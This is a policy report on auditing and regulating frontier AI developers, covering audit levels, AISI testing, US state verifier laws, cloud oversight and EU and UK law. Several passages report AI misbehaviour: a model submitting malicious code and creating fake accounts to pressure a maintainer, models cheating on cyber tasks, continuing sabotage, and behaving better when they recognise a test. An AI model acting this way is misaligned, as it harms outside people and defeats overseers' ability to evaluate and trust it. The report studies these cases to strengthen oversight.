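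| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, company statements, some documents and interviews | Dangers that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the paperwork; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
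| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training records, records of safety decisions, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
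| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of data, models and hardware by several independent teams, with visits at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, confirm that it had followed its release rules, and check that the tested model was the one customers were using. A level 3 auditor could rule out secret training runs above an agreed size. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company, or a country, is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind a possible agreement between the United States and China.

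They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage work among the first examples. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

The levels measure how hard an auditor looked, not how safe the company is, so a thorough audit could find that its safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits also need meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to meet them. Without a standard, an auditor can confirm only that a developer followed its own rules, which may be weak. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might be paid to do such audits, so their conclusion that the industry needs many more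 audits calls for some caution. But their cost estimates are low enough that money should not be the main obstacle, since a million dollars is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

### What has changed since January 2026?

Some developers have since given outsiders more internal access. Apollo Research has begun a pilot with OpenAI of what it calls embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside the developer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) explains how this could apply to the AI monitors that developers use to watch the agents working for their own staff. Evaluators would test, for example, whether the monitors cover every internal use and would detect an agent that had begun to run itself without permission. Customers could not test this because the agents are used only inside the company.

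METR has also taken on a wider range of work. It investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's November system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, includes a METR report on capabilities (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

This work includes parts of what Brundage and colleagues ask for at level 2, but neither a pilot nor a report on one model is an audit of a company. METR also depended on Anthropic to gather the transcripts for its review, and Anthropic's first scan missed a whole set by mistake. A company that wanted to hide something could leave out transcripts on purpose, and a level 2 auditor would be unlikely to notice.

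### Britain's private assurance market

The UK government hopes that private firms will do much of the work of AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and work as claimed. In 2024 its technology department estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance and that 84 of them specialised in it. In its 2025 roadmap for the industry, the government promised an £11 million innovation fund and a voluntary code of ethics for the profession. It also named limited access to information as one of the obstacles that assurance firms faced.

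Access is a much smaller obstacle for use-level duties. A firm hired to check a bank's lending software can get most of what it needs from the bank, including the applications the software rejected. But to test a frontier model before release, the firm needs the developer's permission. A fund may produce better tests and a code may produce more careful testers, but neither can force a developer to give testers access.

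In October 2026 the UK government promised to support "AI verification", which the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes as checking claims about how AI systems have been developed, tested and assessed. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues mean by auditing a developer, and it would fill a gap. The government gave no budget or timetable and promised only more details "in the coming months". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he did not say who would decide whether their control was adequate.

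### What AISI can find out and what it cannot demand

AISI is the public alternative to these firms. It does not need developers' fees, and it can call on government experts in cyber security and defence science. AISI, founded in 2023, reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It tests models before and after release and helps companies strengthen their safeguards, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

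Outside testing has made models safer. Brundage and colleagues credit the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart with finding problems that developers fixed before release. AISI also measures how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

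AISI gets its access by agreement. According to the October announcement, it was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". A developer that refused access, or offered three days when the testers wanted thirty, would break no British law. AISI also cannot order a developer to fix a fault or delay a release, but it can publish a refusal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do. This would put some pressure on developers that care about their reputation, but AISI might hesitate to embarrass a company whose next model it also wants to test.

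When AISI does get access, it can produce very strong evidence of what a model can do. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated company network for testing hacking skills). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security than the small one Claude Mythos Preview beat in April, and that its builders had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

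GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If the runs were independent, this gives 95 per cent confidence that its success rate under the same conditions is at least 78 per cent, because a model with a lower rate would succeed in all 12 less than 5 per cent of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

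The test conditions favoured the model, since AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The test shows that even a well-defended company should prepare, because somebody may eventually run an equally capable model without safeguards, but it does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into such a company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience. The finding therefore helped defenders, even though AISI had no power over the model.

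Public testers can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network and left the model's internet access on, as was AISI's normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted and that it had since tightened its security and monitoring. AISI and Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour separately and both published their findings, so readers could compare the developer's account with a public body's.

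### What if the model suspects a test?

A test can prove that a model is able to break into a network if the testers properly check that the break-in is real. This check is necessary because models sometimes cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five did. AISI called its count of cheating attempts a lower bound because its monitor may have missed some.

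Showing that a model will behave well is harder, even if the model does not detect the test. If it passes 200 independent runs, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such tasks. A rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 bad actions in a million tasks.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes test results a much less reliable guide to how the model will behave in use. In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. For comparison, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted, so accurate laboratory results did not show how much the cars polluted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but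 a model may learn to act differently under test without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of tasks that it takes to be real, and in a share *r* of test runs it recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. The testers will then see misbehaviour at a rate of

*m* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks. If it never recognises a test, 200 test runs should contain about 20 cases of misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in a billion. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, the rate in tests falls to 0.4 per cent, and testers who require 200 runs without misbehaviour would have about a 45 per cent chance of approving it.

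This is close to a worst case for Mythos 5.2. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and it may behave the same either way. The true value of *r* could therefore be far below 96 per cent, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily find out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company's system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic did use tools that read the model's internal activity to link this awareness to a concrete choice or action in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

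A small experiment suggests that auditors can greatly underestimate a model's misbehaviour if the prompt reveals that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. An auditor who used only the labelled version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it compares only one pair of prompts.

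Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. In another set of AISI tests, Mythos Preview actively continued an act of sabotage 7 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be safer, or it may be better at recognising tests, so AISI advised readers to interpret the results cautiously. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic disagreed over whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

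Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if a developer argues that the model thought nobody real was involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

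One response is to rely less on tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for releasing models in stages, watching how they behave in real use, and renewing permission regularly. This makes sense, because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Monitoring that an audit found adequate in January might therefore be inadequate for a model the developer releases in June.

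### Should the evaluators be public or private?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine auditing systems from high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing themselves when the possible harm to others is great, the risks are uncertain, checking is costly and the information is sensitive. In aviation, for example, public bodies help to design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government oversight.

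Frontier AI is more like aviation in these respects, and it has few developers, so a public body could cover them all. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They would leave black-box tests and audits of security and company governance largely to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff for this.

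The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. Governments may have taken charge of aviation audits because public audits are better, or because crashes made voters demand it. The recommendation therefore depends on the assumption that audits work best when the type of auditor suits the risk. This is plausible, but nine cases cannot prove it.

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the auditing, with governments setting standards and punishing negligence. They argue that most governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that a government that did all the auditing would hold too much power over AI. AISI partly answers the concern about expertise, because it has built a technical team that developers are willing to work with. The concern about power is harder to dismiss, because a government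 may also be a large customer of the company it is testing, or may want the company's investment.

Both proposals combine private auditors with public oversight, but they differ mainly over who should run the deepest tests. There is a good case for a public body to test for dangers such as pathogens, because the testers may need secret information about weapons and their results could help an attacker. Private auditors seem better suited to checking whether a developer followed its own release rules, which takes months of interviews and reading but doesn't require access to state secrets. In Britain, either kind of tester would still need an invitation from the developer.

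## Would licensing the intermediaries make them reliable?

Testers would not need an invitation if the law required developers to hire a government-approved tester. The government would then regulate the intermediary as well as the developer. Several US states took steps in this direction in 2026, and researchers have proposed going much further. But the government has to be able to tell good intermediaries from bad ones, which is far easier when they guard against car crashes than when they guard against biological weapons.

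### How would a market for private regulators work?

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private organisations to regulate AI. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that leaving the rules to industry lets people who do not answer to voters decide questions of value, such as what counts as fair hiring. Under their proposal, governments would decide what results they want, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them.

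Self-driving cars are one of their examples. The government sets a maximum accident rate and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods will meet it. Every car company must sign a contract with one of them. One regulator might write rules and send inspectors, while another might collect data from the cars and use software to spot dangerous driving. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's customers and can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if there are too many.

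The car company wants approval to be cheap and quick, and it can switch to a regulator that makes a better offer. A private regulator might win the company's business by inventing a cheaper way to prevent crashes, which is the main benefit Hadfield and Clark hope for. It might also do so by overlooking dangerous faults. Licensing should discourage this leniency, because a regulator that loses its licence loses every customer at once. Competitors also have a reason to expose a lenient regulator that is taking their customers.

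The government's incentives are weaker. It has to pay for its checks every year, and when they work, there is no visible result. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will. They point out that the US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Boeing was certifying much of its own work, so an independent private regulator might have done better, but someone would still have had to pay to supervise it.

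For frontier models, the proposal uses the example of biological weapons. Each developer would have to hire a licensed company to attack its model and try to get help with making such weapons. A government expert group would license only companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that the model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would rely on their own judgement at first and could add specific measures as they learned more.

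### What have US states passed?

The state laws are more modest. They use the term "independent verification organization", or verifier, for an auditor that the state has approved to assess AI risks. Fathom, a campaign group funded by philanthropists, has promoted the idea in several states, and Hadfield has publicly supported it.

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for approving verifiers. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain which tests they would use. The company being assessed may pay its verifier at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending verifiers for problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

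The law does not require any company to hire a verifier. It gives companies that do a small advantage in court, where an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer could tell a jury that a state-approved body had checked its model, and the injured person could still win. This is a sensible compromise, because if an audit gave complete protection, developers would look for the easiest one, and people harmed by a system it wrongly passed could not win in court.

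A more serious weakness of SB 813 is that verifiers must report every year on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found or what happened to the models they assessed. The agency could keep approving a verifier for years without discovering that the verifier had missed serious faults.

Connecticut's pilot scheme deals with this better. *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) lets the consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. The department can remove a verifier if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier had promised to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. Verifiers must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change. A company can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not against state enforcement. It loses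 that benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. A later act replaced this section with provisions that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes as "substantially similar".

Under Connecticut's act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and the measures for judging it, and the department decides whether to approve them. Fathom nevertheless describes the state as setting the safety goals. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide what risk is acceptable. A department without AI experts may find it hard to improve on an applicant's proposal.

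The table shows where the main measures stood in late 2026. It draws on the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's October overview, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

| Measure | What it does | Must developers hire an auditor? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Sets criteria for approving verifiers | No | Law |
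| California AB 1405 | Creates a public register of AI auditors | No | Law |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Runs a pilot with up to five verifiers | No | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers | Yes | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license verifiers | No | Law; a licensing bill may follow in 2027 |
| Great American AI Act, in Congress | Would create federal licences for verifiers | Yes, twice a year | Discussion draft, published in June |

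Ohio was also considering a verifier bill in July. According to CalMatters, California's AB 1405 will ban unregistered auditors from offering AI audits starting in January 2029 and let people report misconduct by registered auditors.

Illinois requires large developers to buy audits, while California decides who is fit to provide them. The Illinois auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the audit, must describe where the developer broke the law's requirements, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general can read the full report. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complied with the act, which requires developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

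California has repeatedly failed to make AI audits compulsory. Earlier versions of its 2025 laws on frontier developers and companion chatbots required audits, but the final versions did not. Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no proper standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules for auditors. That may not fully explain the trade groups' opposition, because when SB 813 proposed such rules, TechNet opposed the bill and the Chamber demanded changes.

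The Chamber did have a reasonable objection to the version then before the committee, under which a seven-member commission would set standards. No seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Instead of a commission, the final law requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

### Who audits the auditors?

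Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, put this question to the White House in November, after it agreed a deal on AI that she believed contained a giant loophole. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from rules that kept out unaccredited rivals. The question is still fair, because a law that requires audits creates customers for bad auditors as well as good ones.

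Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. The board's inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its conclusion. The AI body would write standards for auditors, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

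This arrangement separates jobs that Hadfield and Clark would give to one private regulator. The auditor would examine the developer but could not write the rules or fine anyone. The overseer would examine the auditor, and a government would still have to decide what happened to a developer that failed its audit. An overseer would make audits more trustworthy but could not by itself stop an unsafe model.

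### What if there are only six customers?

Suppose six frontier developers share three private regulators equally. A regulator that lost one developer would lose half its income, whereas a regulator with 200 customers of the same size would lose 0.5 per cent by losing one. The government would also find it hard to punish a bad regulator. If it revoked one licence, the other two regulators would each have to take on 50 per cent more work, perhaps just as a developer was preparing a release. Everyone would know this, so the threat of revocation would be a much weaker deterrent.

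Hadfield and Clark agree that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share, making it easier for developers to switch regulators, and letting regulators work in many countries. These measures would help in an industry with hundreds of firms, but a global market for frontier AI would add few developers, even though it would add many governments. Easier switching would stop a regulator from overcharging, but it would also help developers leave strict regulators.

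Verifiers in California could earn their income from a wider range of clients, because the law covers AI systems of every kind. A verifier that earned most of its money from checking hospital and recruitment software could afford to lose OpenAI's business over a critical report. But it might not have the skills to test OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities, and the few people who do have those skills would still depend on a few developers.

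Verifiers may depend on developers for more than fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This does not show that METR softened its findings, but a developer that gave fewer credits could have made the investigation much smaller, and a flaw shared across the model family might also have affected the analysis. California's agency will have to decide whether such credits compromise a verifier's independence.

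Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that developers could not shop for favourable terms. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. Anthropic has gone further on payment, calling for government money or a common fund so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Of these ideas, the common fund has the best evidence, since auditors in Gujarat reported far more pollution under a system that included central payment. SB 813 leaves the developer paying the verifier directly.

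### Can a government judge the judge?

A government can supervise a regulator of self-driving cars without understanding the software. If the standard allows 100 crashes a year among a regulator's customers and there are 150, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Catastrophes are too rare to produce anything like crash statistics. Suppose the developers under a strict regulator have a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of enabling a deadly biological attack, and those under a lenient regulator have a 1 in 200 chance. After ten years, the strict regulator would have a 99.5 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lenient one a 95 per cent chance. Their results would almost always look the same, so a government that licensed regulators by results would have no evidence to tell them apart until an attack had happened.

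A government without expertise could fall back on checking the intermediaries' methods, but people do not yet agree on which methods work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The government might then favor the intermediaries with the most documentation.

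Hadfield and Clark reply that supervising regulators should still be easier than supervising companies. A government might watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and compare the information the regulators provide. This argument is convincing for common uses of AI, but with six frontier developers and three private regulators, the government would have only three fewer organizations to watch. Competitors would also be less useful as informers, because a rival can count crashes on public roads but cannot examine a confidential model to see what another regulator missed.

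They also suggest that governments could attack systems that a private regulator has approved. This is a better answer for frontier models because it would produce a measurable result without waiting for a disaster. A body such as AISI could spend several weeks trying to extract dangerous help from an approved model, then compare its findings with the regulator's report. The sample would be small, however. A regulator that missed a serious fault in a third of the models it tested would still have about a 30 per cent chance of passing three such checks.

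The government would also need staff who can break frontier models, as AISI has. Hadfield and Clark accept that their scheme would reduce the need for public experts but not remove it. A government that licensed private regulators to avoid hiring these experts would risk the dependence that Kruck found with credit rating agencies.

An overseer of auditors needs less technical skill for some tasks, such as confirming which version of a model an auditor tested and for how long. But these checks would not reveal that an honest auditor had used an accepted method that no longer worked, which is a real danger when models learn to recognise tests.

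### What could cloud providers see and refuse?

Many developers rent the enormous amounts of computing power they need. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that the companies renting it out could act as intermediaries, much as banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. Unlike an auditor, a cloud provider does not have to ask the developer how much computing power it used.

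Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and uses them at 40 per cent of capacity. The chips together perform 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The customer would reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about two weeks and South Korea's computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in about 145 days. The provider can calculate this from its own records without reading the customer's code.

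Providers also know who is paying, and they can probably tell from how the chips behave whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Heim and colleagues found that providers cannot currently check what data a customer used to train a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Methods that would let a customer prove such facts without revealing secrets need more research. So a provider could tell a government that a developer had trained a model large enough to need testing, but not whether the model was safe.

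A provider could also refuse to serve a developer that lacked a licence, or shut down a dangerous system running on its computers. That could make it a powerful enforcer, though a government would need to tell it which developers to refuse. A cloud company has little expertise in biological weapons and a strong commercial reason to keep a large customer. Developers could also try to avoid notice by splitting their work between providers. If two providers each supplied half of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each would see only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so somebody would have to combine their records to find the total.

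The idea is weakest for developers that own their data centres. Google and Meta can train models on their own computers, so they would be reporting on themselves. Close partnerships create a milder conflict of interest. Amazon and Google, for instance, have both invested in Anthropic and supplied its computing. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company provides to itself. This would stop developers from avoiding the duties by using their own data centres, but the reports still wouldn't come from an independent party. To check Google's account of its own training runs, a government would have to send its own inspectors or obtain records that Google could not alter.

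## Which safety duties need a law, and can one country impose them?

Government inspectors need a legal right to enter a company's data centre or demand its records, unless the company agrees. Several of the six safety duties likewise depend on the developer's consent if no law imposes them. Developers already test their models, admit some outsiders and publish some incidents voluntarily, so a law might change little most of the time. It would matter when a test goes badly and a delay would cost sales, because the developer then has the most reason to stop cooperating. The EU has passed such a law. Britain has not, partly because ministers fear that foreign developers would then withhold their best models from the country.

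### What EU law requires of developers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has bound developers of models with systemic risk since August 2025. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and secure both the models and the hardware they run on. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

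The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, require access to source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show how strictly it will use them.

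In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, but not the core duties on model developers. British policy, by contrast, puts more emphasis on how AI is used than on model developers.

The EU relies on intermediaries too. The Act's duty to assess and reduce risks is not much more specific than "AI systems should be safe", so somebody has to decide what an adequate assessment involves. Independent experts did this in a code of practice, with advice from hundreds of organisations, including the developers. Under the code, published in July 2025, developers examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and normally have to bring in outside evaluators.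 If a model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to make a first report.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has the duties in the Act, though, and must show the AI Office in some other way that it meets them. A British firm that ignores one of the UK's principles doesn't have to show compliance to anyone, unless an older law covers the same conduct. The code's drafters and the outside evaluators can weaken an EU rule by interpreting it leniently, but they cannot remove the duty. The AI Office can also check whether a safety measure works.

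The EU's system also has weak points. The code lets each developer define the level of risk it considers acceptable, so two companies could find the same danger and, both in good faith, make different decisions about release. The Act also covers less before a model reaches the market, because its definition excludes models that companies use only for research and development. It is therefore unclear how much the Act would require of a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test, one of the more alarming things models have done.

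### Ten gaps in British law

The most detailed British proposal for a law is *Guardrails for growth*, the November report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The ten gaps it lists fit the six safety duties fairly well, though a few could go in more than one row.

| Safety duty | Gaps the committee found in Britain | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Assess dangerous capabilities before release | No definitions of acceptable harm and risk; no safety evidence required before release | Evaluation compulsory, but developers largely define acceptable risk |
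| Let outsiders check | No legal power to obtain access to models; no independent verification of safety claims | AI Office can demand access; the code normally calls for outside evaluators |
| Keep the model secure | Too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Security compulsory, with thinner coverage before a model is on the market |
| Report serious incidents | No compulsory reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers | Reporting compulsory |
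| Stop or withdraw an unsafe model | No power to restrict or halt deployment; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model within the EU |
| Fit each use to its setting | Inadequate liability and redress | Separate rules for high-risk uses |

Nine of the ten gaps mainly concern the developer. Sector regulators could not close these gaps by working harder, because the developer is usually outside their remit. The tenth also involves the developer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the law does not target the companies that create and shape AI systems.

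A law is most clearly needed where a developer can refuse to cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. If AISI thought a model should wait another month and the developer wanted to release it on Monday, the developer could go ahead unless there was a legal power to stop the release.

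Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the case for requiring evidence before release is stronger for open-weight models than for equally capable closed ones.

Tests cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose evaluators agree that a model raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900. Deciding whether faster medical research justifies that increase is a judgement about values. The committee wants the government to make such judgements and answer to Parliament for them. At present the developer makes them by deciding whether to release the model, and the people who would bear the risk have no say.

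Whistleblowers could tell a regulator things that a developer would rather hide. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October that they had left over safety concerns. British employment law protects workers who report a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. But skipping a safety test doesn't breach any British legal duty, so an employee who reports it has to argue that the model is dangerous, which may be what the test would have shown. A legal duty to test would protect employees who report skipped tests, as well as the public.

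The committee thinks more than one law is needed. It wants targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international agreement. The general duty is the most ambitious of its domestic proposals. British workplace safety law has worked this way since 1974, when Parliament required employers to protect their staff as far as was reasonably practicable, without trying to list every hazard. Such a duty can cover dangers nobody foresaw when Parliament passed it. But it leaves a great deal to interpretation, and American employers used a similar freedom to adopt grievance procedures that satisfied judges but did little for employees. The general duty would need a regulator able to judge whether safeguards work in practice, even when a developer's written policies look good.

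### Who would hold the new powers?

The committee has good reason to propose a regulator separate from AISI. AISI's testers learn a lot from informal conversations with developers' staff, who may speak less freely to someone who could fine their employer. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

The separation would be hard to maintain in practice. A regulator deciding whether to halt a release would want AISI's test results, and should not decide without them. If AISI handed them over, developers would soon treat talking to AISI as talking to the regulator. If AISI withheld them, the regulator would have to repeat the tests with its own specialists. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, and Britain would struggle to find another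 hundred. The best arrangement is probably to give AISI a legal right of access, require it to pass on serious findings, and leave penalties to the regulator. Developers would still be more guarded, but AISI would no longer depend on their goodwill for access.

Others in Parliament want a body with a wider remit. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and enforce the law across the whole supply chain. The regulator would cover, for example, both the developer of a hiring model and the employer using it. It would also face the earlier objection that a new body would have to learn medicine, banking and every other field from scratch.

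A less disruptive proposal, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, would create an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators. The Authority would check that regulators took account of AI, look for gaps between their remits and accredit independent auditors. Companies that develop, deploy or use AI would have to let those auditors examine their systems. Holmes first introduced the bill in 2023 and brought it back in 2025, but as a private member's bill it has little chance of becoming law without government support.

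Holmes's Authority could pool incident reports from different regulators. It could do much less about an unsafe model, because coordinating regulators doesn't give them powers they lack. Its audit requirement would help more, but someone would still need the power to act on any danger an auditor found. The Holmes and *Guardrails for growth* proposals could work together, with one body coordinating the regulation of uses and another regulating developers.

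### The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

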